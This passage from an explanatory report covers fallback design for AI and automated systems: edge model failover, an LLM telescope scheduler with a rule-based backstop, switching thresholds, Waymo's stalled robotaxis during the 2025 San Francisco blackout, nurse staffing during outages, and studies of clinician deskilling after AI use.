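The researchers shut down each of six servers in turn. FailLite restored every application, in 175.5 milliseconds on average, with a 0.6% loss of accuracy. Memory could hold full-size backups for only 86% of the applications. In a simulation of 100 servers with much less spare capacity, FailLite still restored every application, but with a 4.5% loss of accuracy. Full-size backups in memory restored about half of the applications.

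The recovery time is counted from when the system detects the failure. Detection took about another 65 milliseconds on a wired network. It is much slower over Wi-Fi, where Gudipaty and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds on average because they waited longer to avoid false alarms. Switching to a loaded backup then took only 3 milliseconds. In another of their tests, detection took about 6 seconds. A designer who wants faster recovery on a poor network should therefore work on detection first.

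On a ward where readings arrive once a minute, even a 6-second delay hardly matters, but the loss of accuracy does. The published losses are averages for general image recognition. An average loss of 0.6% could include a much larger loss in rare cases, such as patients who are suddenly getting worse. The hospital should run both models on data from its own past patients and count how many of those who suddenly got worse each model misses.

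*Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation*, by Hanafy, Wu and colleagues, considers backups that give less accurate answers, respond more slowly or take input less often. In one example, a server lacked the capacity to run a backup at 24 video frames a second but could run it at 10. In a simulation of ten small computers, smaller backup models kept accuracy high for up to 17 applications, compared with 10 for full copies. The paper warns that lower accuracy could be life-threatening in some uses, such as detecting objects for a driverless car.

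For the ward, it may be better to score patients less often. A local computer could score them every five minutes instead of every minute and still meet the ward's ten-minute limit. It would have five times as long for each score, so it might be able to run a larger and more accurate model.

### A telescope with four levels

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set of levels for a solar telescope on the Chinese coast, where the team installed the system in April 2026. Normally a language model in the cloud plans the observations, using reports from other software about clouds, image quality and activity on the sun. If the connection fails, the design calls for a smaller language model on site to take over, and the reports shrink to plain data summaries. If that model fails too, the telescope returns to its older rule-based scheduler, which had already run for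 two and a half years. The last level is manual observation.

The older scheduler also checks every command from the language model against physical limits, much as the switch does in Simplex. Tong and colleagues conclude that the system can never become less capable than the old automation. That is convincing for dangerous commands but less convincing for poor choices, because a plan that points the telescope at the wrong region of the sun could pass every physical check and waste a morning. The software that triggers the switch wouldn't detect the mistake either, because it tests only whether the language model responds.

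Tong and colleagues had not yet compared the local model with the cloud model because the station lacked the necessary graphics hardware, so the first fallback has no accuracy figure. This matters more because they plan to cut the telescope off from outside networks in regular use, which would make the local model the main one. They had tried the system at only one site, and most of their tests used archived images. They had not tested it in heavy snow or dust storms, when a remote station may also be more likely to lose its connection.

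### Switching too often

The telescope's software moves down a level after three failed checks in a row and moves back up after a single success. This works well if the connection is either good or completely down, but less well if it is intermittent.

Suppose that each check succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The first failure then takes 2 checks on average. Two failures in a row require that first failure and then one more check, which has a 50% chance of succeeding and restarting the count, so they take 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 checks on average. By the same reasoning, three in a row take 2 × (6 + 1) = 14. Moving back up takes 2 checks, so the system goes down and up again every 16 checks on average, which is one switch every 8 checks.

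If the software needed three successes in a row to return, moving up would also take 14 checks, and the system would switch every 14 checks. The rate of switching falls by 43%. The benefit depends greatly on how bad the connection is:

| Share of checks that succeed | Checks between switches, returning after one success | Checks between switches, returning after three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 556 | 557 |
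| 80% | 78 | 80 |
| 50% | 8 | 14 |
| 20% | 5 | 80 |

A stricter rule for returning to the cloud model makes almost no difference on a good connection, but on a very bad one it prevents the system from switching back every time a check happens to succeed.

Each switch between models on the ward can confuse the nurse. If the two models disagree about one patient in 20, a switch will on average change the alert status of one patient whose condition hasn't changed. At one check a minute and a 20% success rate, this would happen about 12 times an hour under the telescope's rule, but less than once an hour if three successes in a row were required.

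The stricter rule keeps the ward on the weaker local model for two extra minutes after every real interruption, or 24 minutes a day if there are 12 interruptions. Since the local model detects 80% of deteriorating patients instead of 90%, the ward would miss fewer than 2 more in every 1,000 of them. The steadier scores justify this small loss. If the fallback were paper rounds, an extra 24 minutes a day would do much more harm, and a quick return would be easier to justify.

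For moving down, three failures are a reasonable number, as with missed heartbeats, and the wait fits well within the ward's ten-minute limit.

In early Simplex designs, the simple controller traditionally stayed in charge for good once it had taken over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is safe and avoids repeated switching, but it gives up the capable controller after one brief fault. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, instead set a minimum time before control could return to the capable controller. Their 2026 design replaced this fixed time with a requirement that the robot be back in a region where its simple controller was certain to stabilise it.

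A hospital could set a similar condition for its mobile link, such as 19 successes in the last 20 checks. The ward would then almost never switch to a bad link, but with 12 interruptions of six minutes each day, it would spend an extra 3.6 hours on the local model. A reasonable compromise is to require three successes at first and double that number each time the link fails again within an hour.

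### Returning to normal

Restoring a connection can also cause problems. Suppose the ward has only the cloud model, and the link is down from 3:00 to 9:00. When it returns, the gateway sends six hours of stored readings in a few seconds. The ward normally has two alerts an hour, so if the software treats these readings as new, the tablet will sound about 12 old alerts at once. One may be for a patient whose oxygen fell at 3:40 and who has since recovered. Staff could then easily miss an alert for a patient who is in danger at 9:00.

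The software should therefore combine each patient's stored readings into one result and compare it with the current readings:

| Readings from 3:00 to 9:00 | Readings now | What the tablet does |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Sounds one alert, with the current values |
| Abnormal | Normal | Lists the patient silently for a check within the hour |
| Normal | Normal | Nothing |
| Missing | Normal | Lists the patient as "not monitored", with the times |

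Patients with missing readings need a separate entry, because a normal reading at 9:00 doesn't show that the patient was well at 5:00. If a local model was running during the outage, the software should also leave out alerts that a nurse has already dealt with.

Models that use trends also need the older readings. If a model uses the past six hours of readings, its first score after the outage will be based on only a few minutes of data. The tablet should mark the score as provisional until the stored readings have loaded.

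The model also has no data on treatments that staff recorded only on paper. If a nurse gave a patient oxygen at 4:10, the stored readings show the patient's oxygen level improving, and the model may score the patient as recovering unaided. Staff should therefore enter treatments and their times before they enter routine measurements. The software should not automatically cancel a decision made during the outage, such as checking a patient every hour, because the nurse who made it may have seen something that the sensors don't measure.

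A nurse should confirm the move back from paper before it happens. If the scores return halfway through a round, the nurse should still finish the round, because the remaining patients may have gone longest without a check.

Late data must not replace the data that the system used. *HeartSteps*, an app that encourages people to exercise, used estimated step counts when the real ones were late. According to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, the real counts later overwrote the estimates, and nobody could reconstruct why the app had made its decisions. On the ward, overwriting data could make it look as if a nurse had ignored a low oxygen reading that had not yet arrived. The record should keep both versions, with the time of each measurement and the time it reached the tablet.

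Finally, the hospital should review the period without full monitoring. It can run the cloud model on the stored readings and list any patients the model would have flagged but nobody checked. It should do this for every patient, whereas in the Philips recall doctors had to choose which recordings to reprocess.

The same review can measure how well the local model works. At 78 minutes a day, the ward would use the local model for about 475 hours a year, and the cloud model can score the same readings afterwards for comparison. Both models may miss the same patients, so the hospital should also compare their scores with patient outcomes.

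## Handing the work to people during an outage

Most fallback plans end with a nurse, an operator or a driver taking over. This works if someone is free and knows what has gone wrong. In a large outage, many machines may need someone to take over at once, while staff are busy with other effects of the outage.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. That was nearly a third of the city, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets.

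Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first asked a remote assistant, a member of staff, to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited where it was until an answer came. The assistant doesn't drive the car but sends it advice about the safest action, and the car typically then proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

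In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) dates the trouble to about 5 p.m. Some signals had been dark since noon without causing its cars notable difficulty. Then the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. The city's side of the story comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

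| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the street |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to exceed what the staff can answer quickly |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car blocks its way. It arrives 40 minutes late |
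| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also answering about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA does not record what happened to the patient who was waiting for the ambulance.

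According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two each. Many reports mistakenly give the number of stops, "more than 1,500", as the number of stalled cars. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary traffic. The company at first refused to give regulators the figure, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*), and released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

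The city identified 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city counts at least four. The city's figures are probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than reporting incidents.

### Two explanations

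Waymo attributes the delays to the confirmation requests, a precaution it introduced in its early days, when its fleet was smaller. The requests had worked in smaller outages. At the March hearing, its representatives said they hadn't suspended the service sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic (The Voice of San Francisco).

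Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The company couldn't help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

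The city's records support that judgement. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline during another emergency. The calls took 38 minutes in total, and the dispatchers got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

But the design of the cars also contributed. When no answer came, their second default was to keep waiting at the junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether such a car should count as Level 4, the category that doesn't rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the better label if the car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

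Waymo could instead let a car cross after, say, a minute without an answer. The 7,000 crossings don't show that this would be safe, because they include cases where the car needed no confirmation or had already received it. Even if none of them led to a crash, the true crash rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,300 (three divided by 7,000), and it could be higher for crossings where the car was unsure. Pulling over before the junction, if there is room, is more cautious.

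### How the queue forms

Driverless cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, such as a closed road or a badly parked lorry, so only a few need it at once and a small staff can support a large fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. A blackout gives every car in the area the same problem at once, so a staff large enough for isolated faults becomes far too small.

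A simple calculation shows how this happens. The 70 operators come from KQED, and all the other inputs are invented. Suppose that an operator answers one request a minute, that 1,500 cars are in the blackout area, and that each car meets a dark signal after every 5 minutes of driving. If cars ask for help at 30% of dark signals, 1,500 moving cars make

1,500 × 0.30 ÷ 5 = 90 requests a minute.

The operators can answer only 70, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't meet new signals, so the number of requests falls as more cars stop. The queue stops growing when the moving cars make exactly 70 requests a minute:

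moving cars = 70 × 5 ÷ 0.30 = 1,167.

The other 333 cars are standing still at any time. Since 70 of them get an answer each minute, each one stands for 333 ÷ 70 = 4.8 minutes. The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 minute |
| 20% | 58 | 1 minute |
| 30% | 333 | 4.8 minutes |
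| 60% | 917 | 13 minutes |

In the first two rows the operators keep up, and a car stops only for the minute it takes to answer. Above a limit of just under 25%, a small increase in requests quickly stops many cars. At 30%, about half of the 333 cars would be stopped within ten minutes of the start. This fits Waymo's account of five fairly normal hours followed by a sudden backlog, although the company hasn't published the figures that would confirm it.

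With the real count of 829 cars instead of 1,500, there would be no queue at 30%. At 60%, about 246 cars would stand still for 3.5 minutes each. But Waymo's operators also had to help cars in other cities, and the figure of 70 operators may be the whole staff rather than the number on duty at one time, so the real capacity was probably smaller.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that a request takes no longer to answer in a blackout than on a normal day. If each one takes two minutes, then even at 30% there are 917 cars standing still for 26 minutes each. The calculation also leaves out the effect of stopped cars on other traffic, which may lead to more requests. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to release them in a particular order. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning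 requests can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

### Ways to shorten it

Starting from the worst case in the table, in which cars ask at 60% of dark signals, an operator of a fleet could make any of these changes:

| Change | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 917 | 13 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 333 | 2.4 minutes |
| Half as many requests | 333 | 4.8 minutes |
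| 1,000 cars instead of 1,500 | 417 | 6 minutes |

Halving the number of requests gets as many cars moving as doubling the staff, without adding to the wage bill. Waymo has mainly worked on reducing requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and lets one person settle a question that hundreds of cars would otherwise have sent in separately. The company has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but they may do little in an earthquake, when cars would need help with blocked roads and damaged bridges.

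Removing cars works well because the operators in this example can keep only 583 moving. Every car above that number stands still, so sending 500 away removes 500 from the queue. If the fleet doubled to 3,000 with the same staff, 2,417 would stand still. The calculation supports Koopman's advice to suspend the service early. A late suspension helps more slowly because the cars already stuck still have to get off the streets. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

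Adding staff is the most expensive choice. An early draft of a California bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger cars at all times, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later draft relaxed this to one for every five (California Assembly Transportation Committee), a ratio that does not appear in SFCTA's list of what the signed law requires. In the example, one for every five means 300 operators, enough even if every car requested help at every dark signal. But a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 operators instead of 70, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. A reserve that can start work within minutes would cost less. Waymo told the city in March that it could add assistants to meet demand and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not say by how many people.

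The emergency hotline needed far fewer people than the cars did. Dispatchers' calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, including time on hold, so on average about half a call was in progress at any moment. If the calls came at random, three people who did nothing else could have answered 98% of them immediately. Answering police officers and other callers would have taken a few more people. According to SFCTA, Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests from its cars, which suggests that the hotline and the cars shared staff or systems. An emergency line should have its own staff, so that routine requests can't delay it.

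If the phone networks had failed too, adding operators would not have helped. Smith points out that the cars would have had no way to receive assistance, and they could have stopped in large numbers, as Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan.

### The 30-second rule

California now limits how long driverless car companies can keep emergency services waiting. The limits come from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and from regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026 (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Companies must staff a dedicated phone line so that someone who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to a voice link on the car, for firefighters or police officers standing next to it. Officials can also send a message closing an emergency zone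 to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms. The longest call in December lasted 106 times the new limit.

The 30-second limit applies to answering the call, not to moving the car out of an ambulance's way. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. Under SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, companies must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, starting in July 2028. If a car still blocks emergency vehicles more than 30 minutes after the request, the company can face a fine of up to $10,000 (SFCTA's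 *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

On 4 July, three days after the 30-second rule took effect, Waymo cars again blocked San Francisco streets for hours when they ran out of battery while idling in holiday traffic, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks, and others trapped shuttle buses. Answering the phone quickly would not have got the cars moving, because their batteries were empty. In a letter to the state, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor complained about the stopped cars and asked for proof that fleets can cope with large events. Within a week, the federal road safety agency had warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking emergency crews and demanded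 changes by the end of the month (KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026)).

By November, Waymo was acting earlier. It reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused the service at about 11 a.m. that day (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026)). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)). Five days later, with more storms forecast, the company paused its Bay Area rides before the weather arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, but it only works for events that can be forecast, which excludes substation fires and earthquakes.

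### Nurses as the fallback

The invented ward has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that all 20 patients lose their risk scores and the hospital wants a nurse to check each of them every hour. If a check takes five minutes, including the paper chart, the work comes to

20 × 5 = 100 minutes in every hour,

which takes 1.7 nurses who do nothing else. If three nurses work the night shift and their usual duties fill 70% of their time, they have the equivalent of 0.9 nurses to spare. Hourly checks for everyone are then impossible, and a plan that calls for them will fail on the first night. The hospital could choose among these:

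| Plan | Nurses needed |
|---|---|
| Check all 20 patients every hour | 1.7 |
| Check all 20 patients every two hours | 0.8 |
| Check the 5 patients at highest risk every hour and the other 15 every four hours | 0.7 |

The last plan fits and gives the most attention to the patients most likely to get worse. But its ranking comes from the last scores before the failure, so nurses should revise it after every round. The five-minute estimate is also uncertain, because nurses who rarely do manual rounds may have become slower at them.

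Suppose a hospital has five such wards on the same network and keeps two spare nurses on each shift. They can easily cover one ward whose gateway has failed. If the network fails, all five wards need help. Even the plan that needs the fewest nurses takes 3.6 in total, while hourly checks for everyone take 8.3. The hospital could manage the smaller plan by also using spare staff time on each ward, but in a storm that time may go to newly injured patients. The hospital should decide beforehand which wards get the spare nurses and whom to call in from home. If the nurses called in need an hour to arrive, the plan has to work without them until then.

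### Taking over suddenly

Even when enough people are available, they may need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator needed about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers' steering took about another 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A plan based on the average driver would therefore give slower drivers too little time, and a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet have full control.

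These experiments involved one driver and one car. A nurse who takes over 20 patients has much more to find out, so the times don't apply directly to a ward. They do suggest that the first minutes after a handover are the riskiest. The hospital can reduce the risk by warning nurses before the system stops. For example, if the gateway is running on its battery, the tablet can give an hour's notice.

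A sudden takeover is harder still when people don't know what has failed. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators' final report (2012) describes serious errors by the crew, but also the lack of a clear cockpit display of the speed discrepancy, which the computers had detected.

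Too much information can be as bad as too little. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the Health and Safety Executive's 1997 report. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*, which a common guideline defines as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

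If the mobile link fails and the software treats each bed separately, the tablet will sound 20 alarms for missing scores, and the nurse may have to silence each one before starting a round. The software should detect that all the beds lost their scores at the same moment and send one alarm for the shared cause. An alarm for a single patient, such as one from a bedside monitor that still works, must remain separate and sound different.

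### What the person needs to know

A handover message should cover what has failed, since when, what nobody is watching, and what to do first. Both examples below are invented:

| Information | To a nurse on the ward | To a city's emergency dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| What has failed | "No risk scores. Sensors and call buttons still work." | "Our cars are waiting for remote help at dark signals." |
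| Since when | "Last scores at 14:20." | "Since 17:00." |
| What nobody is watching | "Beds 1–20: no alerts if a patient gets worse." | "40 cars have stopped in traffic. Map attached." |
| What to do first | "Check bed 7 now, then beds 12 and 3." | "Avoid 7th Street. Call this number to have a car moved." |

The first line should also list what still works, so that the nurse doesn't waste time checking it. It should give the time of the last good data. On the ward, the tablet sounds ten minutes after the scores stop, so if the message gave the time of the alarm, the nurse wouldn't know that nobody had been watching for the previous ten minutes.

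The third line is the easiest to leave out, because a designer may assume the user can infer it from the first. A nurse who reads "mobile link down" may not realise the scores depend on that link. Similarly, San Francisco's dispatchers had to learn from blocked crews where the cars were. SB 1246 would require companies to tell local authorities the location and status of their vehicles during a system-wide failure, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

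For the last line, the software can order the beds by last known risk, but it should also take into account the time since a nurse last visited each one.

A nurse also needs to answer the message, because if two nurses see it, each may assume the other is doing the round. One of them should tap the tablet to accept the beds, and if nobody does so within two minutes, the tablet should call the nurse in charge. When two nurses share the round, the tablet should record who has which beds.

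Research on handovers between doctors supports using a fixed format and having the receiver repeat the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients this way. The doctors gave information in a set order, including how ill the patient was, what to do next and what might go wrong. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed. A message on a tablet also conveys much less than a conversation between two doctors.

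If the tablet itself has failed, it can't show a message. The battery-powered box at the nurses' station will still buzz, but the buzz signals only that something has failed. A printed card next to the box can list the beds to check and the technician's phone number, with a space to write the time.

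## Keeping people able to work without the system

A handover plan works only if the nurse who takes over can still do the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from factories and aircraft to explain why automation makes this less likely. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Operators then stop doing the easy work every day, so they lose the practice that the difficult work depends on. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need more skill than normal even though their skills have declined.

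When an experienced operator changes a chemical plant's output by hand, a few adjustments bring the plant smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from the last correction. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often.

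A workplace can lose its ability to manage without AI in three ways. Experienced staff can get out of practice, new staff may never learn the work, and the employer may cut the posts of people who could do it. On the invented ward, a nurse who has relied on risk scores for five years may be slower to notice a patient getting worse. A nurse who joined last year may never have done a full round without scores. Training can help both nurses, but it can't make up for a third whose post has been cut.

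### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known medical evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

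Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months afterwards:

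| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

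They adjusted for age and sex to answer the objection about patients, and the fall remained about as large. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that change should have raised the rate. The rate also fell at all four centres. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and it can greatly affect what doctors find. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found larger polyps in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms.

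The 25.3% rate with AI is consistent with either explanation. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the software making up about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. The study included no centres that had never used the software, whose rates over the same months could have shown which explanation was right.

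Even if the effect is real, doctors with an average of 28 years' experience probably didn't forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less focused and less motivated when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, suggests that doctors may instead shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as inspecting hidden folds of the bowel. This does no harm while the software works, but when it stops, spotting adenomas gets too little attention.

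### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
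|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the doctors, largely because the three with the lowest rates did far fewer examinations in the last phase.

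This result doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. Counting only larger polyps could also hide a decline in finding small ones. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors there may have missed mainly the less serious growths.

The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. The Polish study is more relevant to planning for outages, because an outage affects people who were relying on the system a minute earlier and have no time to get back into their old habits.

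A Japanese hospital put AI detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through experience alone, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team acknowledged that the effects were hard to separate because doctors constantly switched between the two kinds of room.

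*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the Polish result as a "signal", a category for single studies and designs that leave room for other explanations. That seems fair. A hospital shouldn't assume that its staff will lose a fifth of their ability, as the Polish figures would imply, but the evidence is strong enough to justify measuring what they can do without AI.

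### Which skills suffer

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 laboratory experiments on how people perform when automation fails. It ranked systems by how much of the work the machine did, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The more the machine did, the better people performed in routine operation and the worse they performed when it failed. Performance during failures was most likely to suffer once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

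On the invented ward, nurses decide whom to visit when the tablet shows 20 risk scores, but not when it shows an instruction such as "Go to bed 7". Routine instructions may save time every day, but the nurses would get less practice at setting priorities, which they would have to do themselves in an outage.

Experiments like these usually last hours or days, so they mostly show people losing track of what a machine is doing and give less evidence about how skills fade over years. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. Their simulator experiments with nuclear plant operators did not show the same trade-off.

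Studies of airline pilots come closer to measuring long-term loss of skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were a little rusty but could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. But Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a decline in fine control among pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand.

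If nurses resemble pilots in this respect, those who have used the AI for years can still count breaths and measure blood pressure. They may find it harder to remember how the patient in bed 12 looked two hours ago, decide whom to check next, or notice that a reading makes no sense. A refresher course that covers only how to take measurements would then miss the skills most at risk.

### Whether frequent outages keep people in practice

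Staff at a site with daily outages may well stay in practice. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience in their normal work. Staff who use the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training. Operators in a North American control room that loses its software for 42 minutes a year get almost no practice at working without it.

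No published study appears to compare staff at sites with frequent outages with staff at reliable ones. The nearest evidence, from colonoscopy, is conflicting. Doctors in both Poland and Japan did about half of their work without AI, but unaided detection fell in Poland and did not fall in Japan. If the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, doing half of the work unaided didn't prevent it. The periods without AI were also planned, so the doctors knew from the start of each examination that they would get no help from it.

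Real outages may give nurses less useful practice than their frequency would imply. On the invented ward, the mobile link is interrupted 12 times a day, but only about two of those interruptions last long enough for the tablet to sound. After it sounds, the link stays down for another six minutes on average. A manual check takes five minutes, so the nurse typically checks one patient before the scores return. The ward's nurses would get a lot of practice at starting a round but very little at looking after 20 patients for a whole night.

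Staff also get little feedback on the decisions they make during an outage. A nurse who overlooks a deteriorating patient may never find out, and people learn little from decisions whose results they don't see. The hospital can easily correct this by sharing its review of the stored readings, and what later happened to the patients, with the nurses who did the round.

Frequent outages can also do harm, because staff who expect the system to fail may stop paying attention to it even when it works. On a site with many outages, reducing them and scheduling practice is safer than keeping them as a form of training.

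### Staff who have never worked without it

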